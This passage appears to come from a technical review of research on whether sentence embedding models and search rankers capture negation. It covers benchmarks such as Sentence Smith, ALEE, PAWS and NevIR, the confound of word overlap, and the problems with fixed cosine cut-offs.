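1. A parser converts the sentence into an Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a graph whose nodes are concepts and whose links show how they relate. For "The snake bites the tiger", the node for biting has one link to the snake, as the one that bites, and another to the tiger, as the one bitten.
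2. A rule edits the graph. To negate the sentence, it attaches a negative marker to a randomly chosen node, such as the one for biting. Other rules exchange two nodes, delete a detail, replace a concept with its antonym or replace it with a broader term, such as "animal" for "snake".
3. A language model generates a sentence from the edited graph.
4. An NLI model compares the new sentence with the original. It keeps the new one only if it is more than 90% confident that the two contradict each other.

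For example, negating the node "need" turns "But you need to get somebody like Warren to do it" into the foil "But you don't need to get somebody like Warren to do it". The paraphrase is "You should find someone similar to Warren to handle it". The foil has a Jaccard similarity of 0.91 with the original and the paraphrase only 0.27, so judging by shared wording would strongly favour the foil.

The last step removes many candidates. The five rules produced five sentences from "I'm happy that things are going so well", but only the negation and the antonym version passed. One of the rejected sentences, "Happy things are going so well", came from deleting "I", and the NLI model classified it as following from the original.

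Two people checked 200 of the surviving foils and agreed that nearly all changed the meaning. They also rated 34 to 45% as less fluent than the original. Some foils contain accidental changes, such as the minister David Willetts becoming "David Blankts" and the town of Klingau becoming "Klanau". An encoder might respond to a damaged name rather than the intended edit.

#### How the paraphrases affect the result

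Li and colleagues applied the procedure to two collections of paraphrases. In PAWS, the paraphrases mostly rearrange the original's words, and their average Jaccard similarity with it is 0.90. In the other collection, which ChatGPT wrote, the average is 0.40. The 29 encoders in the study did much better on PAWS:

| Encoder | PAWS | ChatGPT paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-T5 (large) | 95.5% | 82.0% |
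| MPNet, mixed data | 91.3% | 70.5% |
| GTR (large) | 86.2% | 57.8% |
| LaBSE | 97.3% | 55.3% |
| Averaged word vectors (Komninos) | 91.4% | 32.6% |

Sentence-T5 outperformed GTR on both collections, and it also reacted more strongly to negation in HEROS. Averaged word vectors, in the last row, reached 91.4% on PAWS even though they can't represent what a "not" applies to, so a high score doesn't prove that a model can. When a paraphrase has almost the same words as the original, their averages are almost identical, and nearly any edit that changes a word will move the foil further away.

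#### Negation compared with the other edits

Li and colleagues conclude that embedding models do not capture negation well, because negation and antonyms together caused 60% of the errors. But the percentages they report for the five edits add up to 100, so they are shares of all errors rather than error rates. Negation and antonym foils also make up two-thirds of the test. Dividing each edit's share of the errors by its share of the foils gives a fairer comparison:

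| Edit | Share of foils | Share of errors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 36.9% | 29.2% | 0.79 |
| Antonym | 30.0% | 31.0% | 1.03 |
| Deleted detail | 9.6% | 10.3% | 1.07 |
| Broader term | 7.8% | 8.7% | 1.12 |
| Exchanged roles | 15.7% | 20.8% | 1.33 |

By this measure, negation was on average the easiest of the five edits, but accuracy varied widely between encoders, and a few scored 40% or less on negation. The categories also overlap slightly. One foil in the "deleted detail" group reverses the meaning by deletion, turning "The reason for the crash is not known" into a statement that the reason was known.

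The NLI check may also make the test easier, because it keeps only obvious contradictions, which encoders trained on NLI data have already learned to separate. When Li and colleagues instead kept foils that the NLI model rated as probably neutral, Sentence-T5's accuracy on the ChatGPT paraphrases dropped from 82.0% to 72.6%. Sentence-T5 still came first, and the ranking of the 29 encoders changed little.

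That ranking correlated only moderately (0.54) with the ranking on MTEB, a large collection of embedding tasks that many people use to choose an encoder. cde-small-v1, which had the best MTEB rank of the 29 encoders, came 19th.

### ALEE: comparing the foil with a translation

*ALEE* (Any-Language Evaluation of Embeddings) uses the Sentence Smith procedure to make English foils but compares them with a sentence in another language. For example, an encoder embeds the original sentence "The doctor believes the treatment works", the foil "The doctor doesn't believe the treatment works", and a translation of the original into Sursilvan, a variety of the Swiss language Romansh. The encoder should place the translation closer to the original than to the foil.

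An earlier test, *xSIM++* (Chen, Heffernan and colleagues, 2023), used a similar comparison to predict how well encoders could find translations on the web. Encoders had to match foreign sentences with their English originals among thousands of altered copies. But the test grouped negations with antonyms, so its results don't isolate negation.

The texts in *ALEE* come from three collections of translations, FLORES-200 (200 languages), WMT24++ (61) and BOUQuET (275). Each contributes between 558 and 669 English negation foils, which the benchmark reuses for every language. The NLI check is looser than in Sentence Smith. It mainly rejects foils that still mean the same as the original, so more subtle edits remain. The authors inspected 200 pairs from each collection and judged at least 99% valid.

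Averaged over the 17 embedding models in the study, accuracy was as follows:

| Edit | FLORES-200 | WMT24++ | BOUQuET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 83.7% | 84.1% | 76.8% |
| Antonym | 79.9% | 83.1% | 70.3% |
| Broader term | 79.2% | 83.2% | 70.8% |
| Exchanged roles | 78.6% | 80.7% | 71.1% |

Negation was the easiest edit overall in all three collections, but its lead on WMT24++ was less than one percentage point. LaBSE, which was trained to match translations, did slightly worse on negation than on broader terms in all three. Negation was the hardest of the four edits for an encoder from the company Nomic on FLORES-200 and WMT24++.

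An instruction-following version of Multilingual E5 did best on negation, scoring 94.5% on FLORES-200. It was instructed to represent every detail of the text to avoid matching hard negatives, which nearly describes the test. A version of similar size without that instruction scored 92.0%, so the instruction may have helped a little.

#### Larger models

Many newer embedding models are built from decoders, which are large language models that generate text. In a decoder, each token usually takes in information only from earlier tokens, rather than from both sides as in BERT. *ALEE* includes three sizes of one such family, Qwen3-Embedding. Average accuracy over all edits and collections rose from 69.1% with 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% with 4 billion and 80.1% with 8 billion. LaBSE, with about half a billion parameters, reached 87.9%.

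The largest Qwen3 model also scored below the instructed E5 on negation in all three collections, although both received the same instruction. Size helped within the Qwen3 family but did not make up for other differences from E5, which could include training on translations, coverage of rare languages and the type of model. A single family is not enough to judge decoders in general.

#### Longer texts and rarer languages

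*ALEE* also tests texts longer than one sentence. A program splits each text into sentences, tries to edit the first, and moves to the next if the result fails the NLI check. The foil therefore differs from the original in only one sentence, often near the beginning. On WMT24++, accuracy was 9.4% lower for texts of a few sentences than for single sentences, and 15.4% lower for paragraphs. On BOUQuET, it was 16.0% lower for paragraphs. These figures average all four edits, so the drop for negation alone could be larger or smaller.

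The geometry suggests a reason. Scale all embeddings to length 1, so that a higher cosine always means a shorter distance. Let $r$ be the step from the translation's embedding to the English original's, and $d$ the step from the original's to the foil's. The squared distance from the translation to the foil is then

$$\|r + d\|^2 = \|r\|^2 + 2\,r\cdot d + \|d\|^2$$

The encoder gets the triplet right when $\|r+d\|^2$ is larger than $\|r\|^2$, that is, when $2\,r\cdot d + \|d\|^2$ is positive. The second term is always positive, but the first can have either sign, and it matters more when $r$ is large compared with $d$. Changing one sentence in a paragraph probably makes $d$ small, while the mismatch $r$ between the paragraph and its translation remains. The outcome then depends mostly on the first term, and if the directions of $r$ and $d$ are unrelated, accuracy approaches 50%.

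The same reasoning would explain the lower accuracy in rarer languages, where encoders match translations less precisely and $r$ is larger. On FLORES-200, accuracy in a language correlated at 0.77 with the amount of text in that language in a widely used training collection. On the six written varieties of Romansh, models typically scored 10 to 20% below their own averages.

### Why negation looks easy in ALEE and hard elsewhere

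One possible explanation is shared wording. In most of the English tests, the foil shares more words with the original than the paraphrase does. In *ALEE*, the text that both English sentences have to match is in another language and shares almost no words with either, apart from names and numbers, so shared wording can't favour the foil. This is a hypothesis, as the benchmark was not designed to test it.

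LaBSE's results are consistent with it. With foils made by the same basic procedure, the model scored 97.3% when the paraphrases kept most of the wording, 55.3% when they were freer, and 89.6% on FLORES-200, where the anchor is a translation. LaBSE's training on translations could explain the FLORES-200 score, but not the gap between the two English scores.

*Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) reports a similar result from a more extreme English test. It pairs each passage with a long rewrite that preserves the facts and a near-copy with one wrong detail. The rewrites averaged 574 words and the originals 116. F2LLM-v2-80M, a small recent encoder, scored the near-copy as more similar to the original than the rewrite in 99.58% of 8,327 cases, and this bias was strongest where the rewrite was longest. Most of the near-copies changed names, numbers or logical relations rather than adding "not", so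 the result concerns wording more than negation.

The two designs also differ in how far an edit has to move the embedding. In an English triplet, the foil has to be further from the original than the paraphrase is. With a translation as the anchor, the foil only has to be slightly further from the translation than the unedited sentence is. By the formula above, even an edit that preserved the meaning would pass more than half the time if it moved the embedding in a random direction. Sentence Smith's data could be used to check this within English, by taking the paraphrase as the anchor and testing whether it is closer to the original or to the foil. If accuracy rose to the level of *ALEE*, the foreign language would not explain the difference.

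Accidental changes in the generated foils could raise the scores too. If the foil misspells a name that the translation keeps, the encoder can choose correctly without detecting the negation. A comparison with sentences converted to a graph and back without an edit would show how large this effect is, but *ALEE* doesn't report one.

But negation also looks easy when people write the foils. For *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (Kalogeros, Ntalakas and colleagues, 2026), two translation experts introduced single errors into Greek translations of English sentences. Five multilingual encoders compared each English sentence with the correct and the faulty translation, and detected 90 to 95% of the 150 negation errors, 80 to 92% of antonym errors and only 47 to 71% of tense and aspect errors. COMETKiwi, a cross-encoder that rates translations, detected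 99.3% of the negation errors.

The low scores for tense show that some edits remain hard to detect even with a foreign-language anchor. Adding "not" does change the embeddings, but the effect can be small. Multilingual E5 got 95.3% of the negation items right, although the two cosines differed by only 0.015 on average. That is enough to choose between two otherwise identical translations, but rewording an English sentence can easily move its embedding further. Kalogeros and colleagues did not vary the wording of the correct translation, so separating the effect of negation from that of shared words requires a test in which the foil and the paraphrase overlap equally with the original.

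## A test that holds shared wording constant

For his audit of similarity checks, Frias built a test in which reversals and paraphrases overlap equally in wording with the original sentence. In most of the English tests, the negation shares far more words with the original than the paraphrase does, so shared wording alone could place the negation closer to it.

Frias first wrote a set of sentence pairs by hand, but word overlap still differed between the two classes he wanted to compare (0.721 against 0.520), so the confound remained. He then had a language model generate the sentences, matched the overlap separately for each original sentence, and used no encoder while building the set.

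### Four variants of each original

Each original has four variants, which combine the same or the opposite meaning with close or distant wording. Here is an invented example for "The old bridge is safe for heavy trucks", with Jaccard similarities in brackets:

| | Same meaning | Opposite meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Close wording | The old bridge is fine for heavy trucks (0.78) | The old bridge is unsafe for heavy trucks (0.78) |
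| Distant wording | Big lorries can cross the ageing span without risk (0.06) | Big lorries cannot cross the ageing span without risk (0.06) |

Meaning changes along each row while the amount of word overlap stays the same, and wording changes down each column while meaning stays the same. Most people would first compare a one-word reversal with a free restatement, but these sit diagonally from each other, so they differ in both meaning and wording.

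Frias made 20 sets like this, ten for each of two tasks. One task is to tell whether two hypotheses are really different, and the other is to tell whether a rewritten instruction still contains its constraint. The sets give 80 pairs, ten per task in each cell of the table. He scored them with nine configurations of seven encoders, where a configuration includes settings such as the vector length and any prefix the encoder expects before the text.

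### AUROC

The results are AUROC scores (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve shows, for every possible cut-off, what share of the same-meaning pairs and what share of the opposite-meaning pairs would pass. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen same-meaning pair has a higher cosine than a randomly chosen opposite-meaning pair. If $S$ holds the cosines of the same-meaning pairs and $O$ those of the opposite-meaning pairs, then, ignoring ties,

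$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|S|\,|O|}\sum_{s\in S}\sum_{o\in O}\mathbb{1}[s > o]$$

Suppose the same-meaning pairs have cosines of 0.92, 0.85 and 0.70, and the opposite-meaning pairs have cosines of 0.88, 0.75 and 0.60. The 0.92 is higher than all three opposite-meaning cosines, the 0.85 is higher than two and the 0.70 is higher than one. The same-meaning pair is therefore higher in 6 of the 9 comparisons, which gives an AUROC of 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score of 0 means that every opposite-meaning pair had a higher cosine than every same-meaning pair.

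Triplet accuracy compares two texts only with their shared original. AUROC also compares pairs from different originals, which is closer to how a program works when it applies one cut-off to every pair. For the balanced comparison, Frias compared close pairs only with other close pairs and distant pairs only with other distant pairs, then combined the two results.

### Results with and without matched wording

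Nine configurations and two tasks give 18 results for the diagonal comparison. In 13 of them the AUROC was exactly 0, so all 100 comparisons between ten reversals and ten restatements came out the wrong way round. The same encoders did far better once the overlap was equal:

| Comparison | AUROC, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Close reversals against distant restatements | 0.000 to 0.040 |
| Same against opposite meaning, equal overlap, hypotheses | 0.490 to 0.808 |
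| Same against opposite meaning, equal overlap, instructions | 0.440 to 0.815 |
| Close against distant wording, same meaning label | 0.975 to 1.000 |

The sizes of the movements follow the same pattern. In the diagonal comparison, the restatement moved the embedding 2.6 to 10.3 times as far as the reversal did in all 180 cases. When word overlap was equal, the reversal moved it further in 29 of 36 comparisons of averages. Frias briefly treated the 180 cases as a main finding before he noticed that they contained the confound he was studying.

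He suggests that this may be why people believe embeddings can't represent negation, and it probably is part of the reason. But in HEROS, the question-answer encoders placed a negated sentence closer to the original than a sentence with a synonym swapped in. Both edits keep nearly all the wording, so some encoders do respond weakly to "not".

The last row of the table shows how strongly cosine follows wording. The score is high partly because Frias made the two levels of overlap very different. When he compared pairs whose overlap differed by only 0.08 to 0.16, scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.93. Changes in wording and changes in meaning have no common unit, so these figures can't show how many times more one matters than the other.

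Frias also scored the close row separately, where the encoder has to distinguish a reversal from an equally close paraphrase. The two strongest encoders, BGE and mxbai, scored 0.900 and 0.895 on the hypotheses and 0.790 and 0.820 on the instructions. On the hypotheses, both scores are above 0.808, the best score for any configuration on close and distant pairs combined, so both encoders must have done worse when the reversal used different words. This is consistent with the geometry in the translation tests, where an edit has less effect if rewording has already moved the embedding a long way.

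An encoder from the company Nomic, with its vectors shortened to 256 numbers, scored lowest, with 0.535 on the hypotheses and 0.440 on the instructions. The shortening doesn't seem to be the cause of the low scores, because the full-length vectors scored 0.490 and 0.550.

All of these numbers are rough. With ten pairs per cell, the 95% interval for BGE's score of 0.900 runs from 0.73 to 1.00, and only 8 of the 18 results for the close row were clearly better than guessing. One language model wrote the pairs, which are mostly short software and clinical instructions, and one person labelled them. Frias is the only author, and nobody had repeated the work when he published it. The inverted result of the diagonal comparison is better supported. It is too extreme to be chance even with ten originals, and two sets of texts that Frias already had showed the same pattern, with AUROCs of 0.000 and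 0.267.

### PAWS: the same words in a different order

*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) is an earlier and much larger test of this kind. It contains 108,463 sentence pairs with high word overlap, some of them paraphrases and some not. The standard example is "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York", which contain the same words but describe opposite journeys.

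Researchers built the PAWS dataset because existing training data led models to rely on word overlap. Of the roughly 400,000 pairs in Quora Question Pairs, only around 1,000 had identical sets of words, and 80% of those were paraphrases. To make harder pairs, a program swapped words of the same type within a sentence, such as two place names, and kept the result if a language model scored it as natural. Most swaps change the meaning, so the team added paraphrases by translating sentences into German and back. Five people judged each pair, and the experiments used only pairs on which at least four agreed.

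A BERT model trained on Quora question pairs classified 90.5% of ordinary Quora test pairs correctly, but only 33.5% of the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. About 31% of those PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so answering "paraphrase" every time would have done nearly as well. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised its accuracy on PAWS to 85.0%, with no loss on the ordinary pairs.

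That BERT model was a cross-encoder, but Zhang and colleagues also tested two methods that embed each sentence separately and compare the embeddings by cosine similarity. With the extra training, an older type of network that reads the words in order improved from 34.8% to 57.6%. A method based on single words and adjacent word pairs improved only from 29.0% to 30.0%, since it keeps almost no information about word order.

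Deng (2026), in *Computation Over Geometry*, updated this test and matched the word overlap of paraphrases and non-paraphrases more tightly. On 900 English pairs, typical search encoders had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.65, and the best of 19 encoders reached 0.70. A cross-encoder from the BGE family scored 0.94 on the same pairs. But three cross-encoders that rate search results scored between 0.54 and 0.64, so reading both sentences together was not enough by itself.

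BGE therefore does well in Frias's test and poorly in Deng's, although both hold overlap constant. Sample size is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the lower bound of the interval around BGE's 0.900 is above 0.70. The tests also use different edits. Frias's close reversals change at least one word, which an encoder can respond to, whereas many PAWS pairs contain the same words in a different order. This fits the results of Li and colleagues, in which encoders made the most errors per foil when two participants had exchanged roles.

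Equal word overlap removes one easy clue, but a test's difficulty still depends on what changed between the sentences. Deng's own results also support this, since three ordinary encoders scored 0.81 to 0.83 on Quora questions with matched overlap, where non-duplicates usually ask about something slightly different.

Deng concludes that a model has to compute sameness of meaning from both sentences, and that the geometry of ready-made embeddings doesn't contain it. To test this, Deng gave a simple linear classifier the two separate vectors that a language model had produced, and it scored close to chance. When the language model processed both sentences together, the same kind of classifier scored 0.90 to 0.96 on Qwen models with at least 1.5 billion parameters, and on Llama 3 and Mistral. Replacing the second sentence with an unrelated one brought the score back to chance, so the classifier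 was using the relation between the two sentences.

The conclusion holds for the encoders as released, but a single vector can encode the distinction. After training on PAWS, three encoders scored 0.87 to 0.93. However, their scores on the matched Quora questions fell to between 0.69 and 0.74, and their correlation with human ratings on the STS Benchmark fell from 0.87–0.90 to about 0.61. Part of that loss may come from the training data, since Deng used PAWS alone, whereas Zhang and colleagues mixed it with ordinary Quora pairs.

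PAWS covers only the close row of the two-by-two design. It can test whether an encoder detects a change of meaning between similarly worded texts, but not whether the same similarity cut-off would also accept a paraphrase that uses different words.

### Wording effects in large language models

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the influence of wording fades as models grow. It uses triplets of an original, a paraphrase and a distractor that shares many of the original's words. The embeddings come from every layer of several models, including Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two dedicated embedding models with 8 and 12 billion parameters.

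Their criterion is stricter than ordinary triplet accuracy because it requires the original and the paraphrase to be closer to each other than either is to the distractor. This would happen by chance a third of the time.

The two embedding models were nearly perfect on a set of factual prompts where the distractor names a different person. For "Justin Fleming was originally from", the paraphrase is "Justin Fleming was native to" and the distractor is "Andrew Durante is originally from". The models struggled with image captions when the distractor changed an attribute or a relation. For example, one caption describes people near a table with "open pizza boxes". The paraphrase rewords the rest of the caption, and the distractor changes "open" to "closed".

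Errors were most common in the models' middle layers and became less common towards the final layers, but didn't disappear. A simple classifier also had the most difficulty identifying individual words from the middle layers. The wording effect therefore can't be explained only by how easily the words can be recovered from each layer, although Rizwan and colleagues caution that such classifiers don't reveal causes.

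These triplets do not hold wording constant, because the distractor keeps most of the original's words and the paraphrase usually replaces more of them, as in Frias's diagonal comparison. A failure on the pizza caption shows only that the rewording moved the embedding further than the change from "open" to "closed" did. The embedding may still contain some trace of that change. Whether it does may not matter for a search over mixed texts, because the wrong caption comes first either way.

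### Why no single cut-off works

Many programs turn a cosine into a decision by accepting every pair above a fixed number. Even an encoder that registers reversals well can fail here. Suppose one gives the four bridge sentences these cosines with the original:

| | Same meaning | Opposite meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Close wording | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Distant wording | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The encoder scores the faithful restatement above the reversal in both rows, but no single cut-off classifies all four examples correctly. A cut-off of 0.92 separates the close pair but rejects the faithful restatement in the distant pair. A cut-off of 0.66 separates the distant pair but accepts the reversal in the close pair.

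In Frias's data, the best cut-offs for close and distant pairs differed by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median of 0.26. Using one cut-off for both levels of overlap lowered balanced accuracy by 0.05 to 0.15. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of same-meaning pairs that a program accepts and the share of opposite-meaning pairs that it rejects, and guessing gives 0.5. Five cut-offs taken from existing software and published recommendations, ranging from 0.30 to 0.95, did worse still, with a median balanced accuracy of 0.525 and a best result of 0.700. One deployed similarity check that Frias audited flagged none of 71 rewrites, although 56 of them changed the meaning.

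An obvious fix is to make the cut-off depend on word overlap, which is easy to compute. Frias fitted a formula combining cosine and Jaccard similarity on his two-by-two pairs, then tested it unchanged on two other sets of rewrites. Its balanced accuracy was 0.750 on the first set and 0.533 on the second, which came from a separate writing session. Faithful rewrites had Jaccard similarities with the original of 0.11 to 0.50 in the first set but 0.06 to 0.79 in the second, so the relation between wording and meaning differed between the sets.

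The right cut-off also depends on the encoder. Tacheny applied a cut-off of 0.8 to the 1,379 test pairs of the STS Benchmark. With the mixed-data MPNet encoder, 17.5% of the pairs passed, and with the GTE encoder, 84.5% did. People had rated 24.5% of the pairs at least 4 out of 5. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) reports that random pairs of user queries had an average cosine of about 0 with a MiniLM encoder and 0.69 to 0.76 with GTE. A cut-off of 0.55, which suited MiniLM, would have treated nearly every pair of queries as equivalent under GTE.

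Calibration can fix this second problem. Tacheny fitted a separate increasing function for each encoder to convert its cosines to the scale of the human ratings. With raw cosines, people also considered between 29% and 73% of the pairs above 0.8 very similar, depending on the encoder. After calibration, this share was between 79% and 86% for all six encoders. But like the correction for the average cosine in HEROS, an increasing function never changes which of two pairs scores higher. A close reversal that outscored a faithful restatement therefore still does, and the AUROC stays the same.

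Caches that reuse a chatbot's old answers have both problems. *Adaptive Semantic Prompt Caching with VectorQ* (2025) replaces the single cut-off with cut-offs learned for individual stored embeddings. In *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, Xin and Abouelseoud (2026) found that a cache with a loose fixed cut-off gave wrong answers to 11 to 34% of requests on their benchmarks, though a human check suggested that faulty labels inflate those rates.

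They then had a small cross-encoder check borderline matches before the cache returned an answer. Without further training, the cross-encoder helped slightly on one benchmark but made results worse on another, where it ranked borderline matches less well than cosine similarity did. After training on borderline cases from each dataset, it did better than the fixed cut-off at all 18 settings they compared. Its AUROC on new cases rose from 0.72 to 0.88 on one dataset and from 0.60 to 0.71 on another, but it still misranked many borderline pairs, even though it processes both texts together.

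## Negation in search: NevIR and CoverageBench-Negate

A search engine compares a short query with much longer documents, and one "not" in either can decide whether a document answers the query. *NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) describes a real case in which Google Search answered a question about what to do after a seizure by listing steps that its source web page had said not to take, including putting something in the person's mouth.

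### How NevIR works

NevIR tests search models on 2,556 pairs of nearly identical documents. The documents come from CondaQA, which contains paragraphs with a negation and versions of each that people edited to undo the negation or change what it applied to. The documents average about 115 words, and the two in a pair typically differ by five to ten words.

For each document, crowdworkers then wrote one query that the other document could not answer. In early trials they tended to copy distinctive words from the document, which would have let simple word matching solve the test. Weller and colleagues therefore banned queries from using any word that appeared in only one of the two documents.

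One pair is about coins. Both documents say that steel alloys replaced nickel in the later 20th century, but they disagree about where:

| | Ending of the document | Query it should answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "except in the United States and Canada" | What countries did not replace nickel with iron alloys in the 20th century? |
| 2 | "throughout the United States, Canada, and elsewhere in the Americas" | What countries replaced nickel with iron alloys in the 20th century? |

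The ban kept "except", "throughout", "elsewhere" and "Americas" out of the queries, so a model has to connect the "not" in the first query with the "except" in the first document.

The labels are not always clear-cut. The first document also implies that other countries replaced nickel, though it doesn't name them, so it has some relevance to the second query. Weller and colleagues asked three people to rank ten pairs, and all three got every pair right. But someone whose true accuracy was 75% would get ten out of ten about 6% of the time. *Preference Is Not Position* (Bian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger check of 76 queries. The reviewer rated the two documents equal for 19 queries and left four unresolved. Bian, Xu and colleagues compared 52 clear preferences with the official labels, and five disagreed. Even a careful reader therefore probably couldn't get a perfect score.

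### Why ignoring negation scores zero

A model gets credit for a pair only if it ranks the documents correctly for both queries. If $s(q,d)$ is the model's score for document $d$ and query $q$, the pair counts as correct when

$$s(q_1,d_1) > s(q_1,d_2) \quad\text{and}\quad s(q_2,d_2) > s(q_2,d_1)$$

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model ranks the correct document first for both queries. Flipping a coin for each query gives $\frac12 \times \frac12 = 25\%$. A model that ignores negation ranks the same document first for both queries, so it gets one right and one wrong in every pair and scores 0%. A score below 25% therefore usually means that the change in the query had too little effect on the ranking, not that the model does the opposite of what it should.

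For a bi-encoder, the geometry shows how large the difference has to be. Scale the document embeddings to length 1, let $\delta = d_1 - d_2$ be the step between them, and write the two query embeddings as $m + e$ and $m - e$, where $m$ is their midpoint. The encoder gets both queries right exactly when

$$e \cdot \delta > |m \cdot \delta|$$

The right-hand side is how much higher the encoder generally scores one document than the other on this topic, however the query is worded. The left-hand side measures how closely the difference between the queries aligns with the difference between the documents. Both differences come from a few words, so $e \cdot \delta$ is usually small, and even a slight general gap in scores can exceed it.

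Two models with the same pairwise accuracy can also behave differently. Vexler, Idan and colleagues (2026), in *NSFL*, report accuracy per query as well as per pair for several encoders, and the other outcomes follow by arithmetic:

| Ranker | Both right | Same document first twice | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Ignores negation | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| E5-base-v2 | 19.1% | 77.1% | 3.8% |
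| BGE-Large-v1.5 | 25.6% | 71.1% | 3.3% |

BGE scores almost the same as random ranking, but when its ranking changes between the two queries, it changes in the right direction nearly eight times out of nine. E5 scores below random on the official measure, yet its ranking also changes in the right direction far more often than in the wrong one.

Vexler and colleagues then replaced the score for the negated query with $2s(q_2,d) - s(q_1,d)$, which exaggerates the difference between the two queries. In the notation above, this changes the second query from $m - e$ to $m - 3e$. BGE's pairwise accuracy rose to 50.8% without retraining, so for many pairs the embeddings already contained the distinction, but the general preference outweighed it. The method needs both the user's query and its opposite, so a search engine would first have to generate the opposite query.

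### Scores in 2023

Weller and colleagues found large differences between types of model. The nine bi-encoders scored between 6.8% and 11.1%, and the best was an MPNet encoder trained on questions and answers. The mixed-data MPNet encoder from HEROS scored 8.1%. TF-IDF, a simple word-matching method, scored 2.0%, which is low by design because of the ban on distinctive words.

Some bi-encoders did respond to the change, but $e \cdot \delta$ often had the wrong sign. The two RocketQA bi-encoders got only 7.8% and 9.1% of pairs right, and one bi-encoder from that family ranked about 20% of pairs exactly backwards.

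ColBERT did somewhat better, with 19.7% for the first version and 13.0% for the second. It keeps one vector per token instead of pooling them. For each query token it finds the most similar document token, and it adds up these best matches:

$$s(q,d) = \sum_{i \in q} \max_{j \in d}\; q_i \cdot d_j$$

In every example that Weller and colleagues inspected, no query token's best match in the document was a negation word. The scoring rule therefore skipped the vector for "not", so keeping a vector for every token didn't help much. The "not" could affect the score only by altering the vectors of the words around it.

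Cross-encoders scored between 22.4% and 50.6%. Three sizes of MonoT5 were in the top four. They were trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of real search queries with matching passages. Accuracy rose with size, from 27.7% for the smallest version to 50.6% for the one with 3 billion parameters.

### Newer models

Two years later, van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, obtained nearly the same scores for the old models and added new ones. Most of the new bi-encoders improved on the best score from 2023, but only one did so by a wide margin:

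| Bi-encoder | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best in 2023 | 11.1% |
| DRAGON | 6.8% |
| gte-Qwen2, 1.5 billion parameters | 11.8% |
| RepLlama | 13.0% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 16.2% |
| Promptriever (Llama 3.1) | 18.1% |
| gte-Qwen2, 7 billion parameters | 19.0% |
| Promptriever (Mistral) | 19.7% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 22.6% |
| GritLM-7B | 39.0% |

Model size alone doesn't explain these results. RepLlama has 7 billion parameters and scored 13.0%, less than the much smaller BGE-Large and E5 encoders that Vexler and colleagues tested. The underlying language model alone doesn't explain them either, because GritLM and one version of Promptriever both start from Mistral but scored 39.0% and 19.7%. GritLM was trained to generate text as well as embeddings, which van den Elsen and colleagues suggest may have helped. They didn't test this, and GritLM's training data also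 differed.

Among cross-encoders, a multilingual reranker from Jina reached 65.2% with only 278 million parameters, ahead of the 3-billion-parameter MonoT5. Three rerankers from the BGE family scored between 32.2% and 43.5%. (A reranker is a slower model that reorders the results of a first search.)

General language models that received both documents together and ranked them scored highest. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 70.1%, rising to 76.9% with five worked examples in the prompt, and its reasoning model o3-mini scored 77.3% without examples. Smaller models ranged from 11.4% for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 to 46.3% for Mistral. These models can compare the two documents directly, whereas a cross-encoder receives the query with only one document at a time. The rerankers in *Rank1* (2025) reached 65.1% to 70.1% without direct comparison, by reasoning before they score each document separately.

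These language models are all from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones would probably do better. It is less clear whether newer embedding models would, because no one appears to have published NevIR scores for those released in 2026. The nearest result is from Bian and colleagues, whose search system gave 70% of the weight to an embedding model from the Qwen3 series and the rest to BM25 (a standard word-matching method) and a related learned method. It scored 10.8%. That score is for the combined system, and Bian and colleagues caution against comparing it directly with published NevIR scores, but it does not suggest that newer search systems have solved the problem.

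### The right document and its near-copy in a list of results

The original NevIR test gives a model only two documents to rank. Bian and colleagues instead put all 2,081 documents from the test set into one collection and searched it. The combined system placed the correct document in the top three for 86% of queries, but the other document in the pair, a near-copy, ranked almost as high. The average rank was 3.96 for the correct document and 4.16 for the near-copy, so a user or chatbot that read the top few results would usually get both.

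Reranking the top 20 results with a BGE cross-encoder raised pairwise accuracy from 10.8% to 43.4%. Reranking them with Qwen3-14B, a language model that graded each document from 0 to 4, raised it to 59.0%. Much of Qwen's remaining error came from equal grades. For 27% of the queries, it gave both documents the same grade, usually the highest, and the system fell back on the original order. When the grades differed, the right document got the higher one 92% of the time.

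The study also shows that pairwise accuracy can mislead. Bian and colleagues trained a simple ranking model on NevIR pairs alone. Its pairwise accuracy was 21.2%, about twice that of the combined search system, but it ranked the right document 92nd on average and its near-copy 107th. NevIR's official score measures only whether the right document ranks above its negation, while a search engine also has to place that document near the top.

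### ExcluIR and the limits of training on NevIR

Users can also put the negation in the query to exclude something. *ExcluIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 3,452 such queries. ChatGPT drafted them from pairs of related documents, and 17 workers corrected the drafts. One example is a query for the location of Friday Harbor Airport "without bringing up Dayton International Airport". A model should rank the Friday Harbor document above the Dayton one, and random guessing would do so 50% of the time.

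The two documents here are easy to tell apart, but the query names the thing the user doesn't want, which draws the query's embedding towards the wrong document. BM25 scored 53.5%. Bi-encoders that Zhang and colleagues trained on Natural Questions, a set of questions with answers from Wikipedia, scored between 58.8% and 68.3%. The same kinds of encoder scored only 54.0% to 57.4% when trained on HotpotQA, the source of the document pairs. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety of Natural Questions. Another likely reason is that HotpotQA questions need both documents of a pair, which trains encoders to rank both highly.

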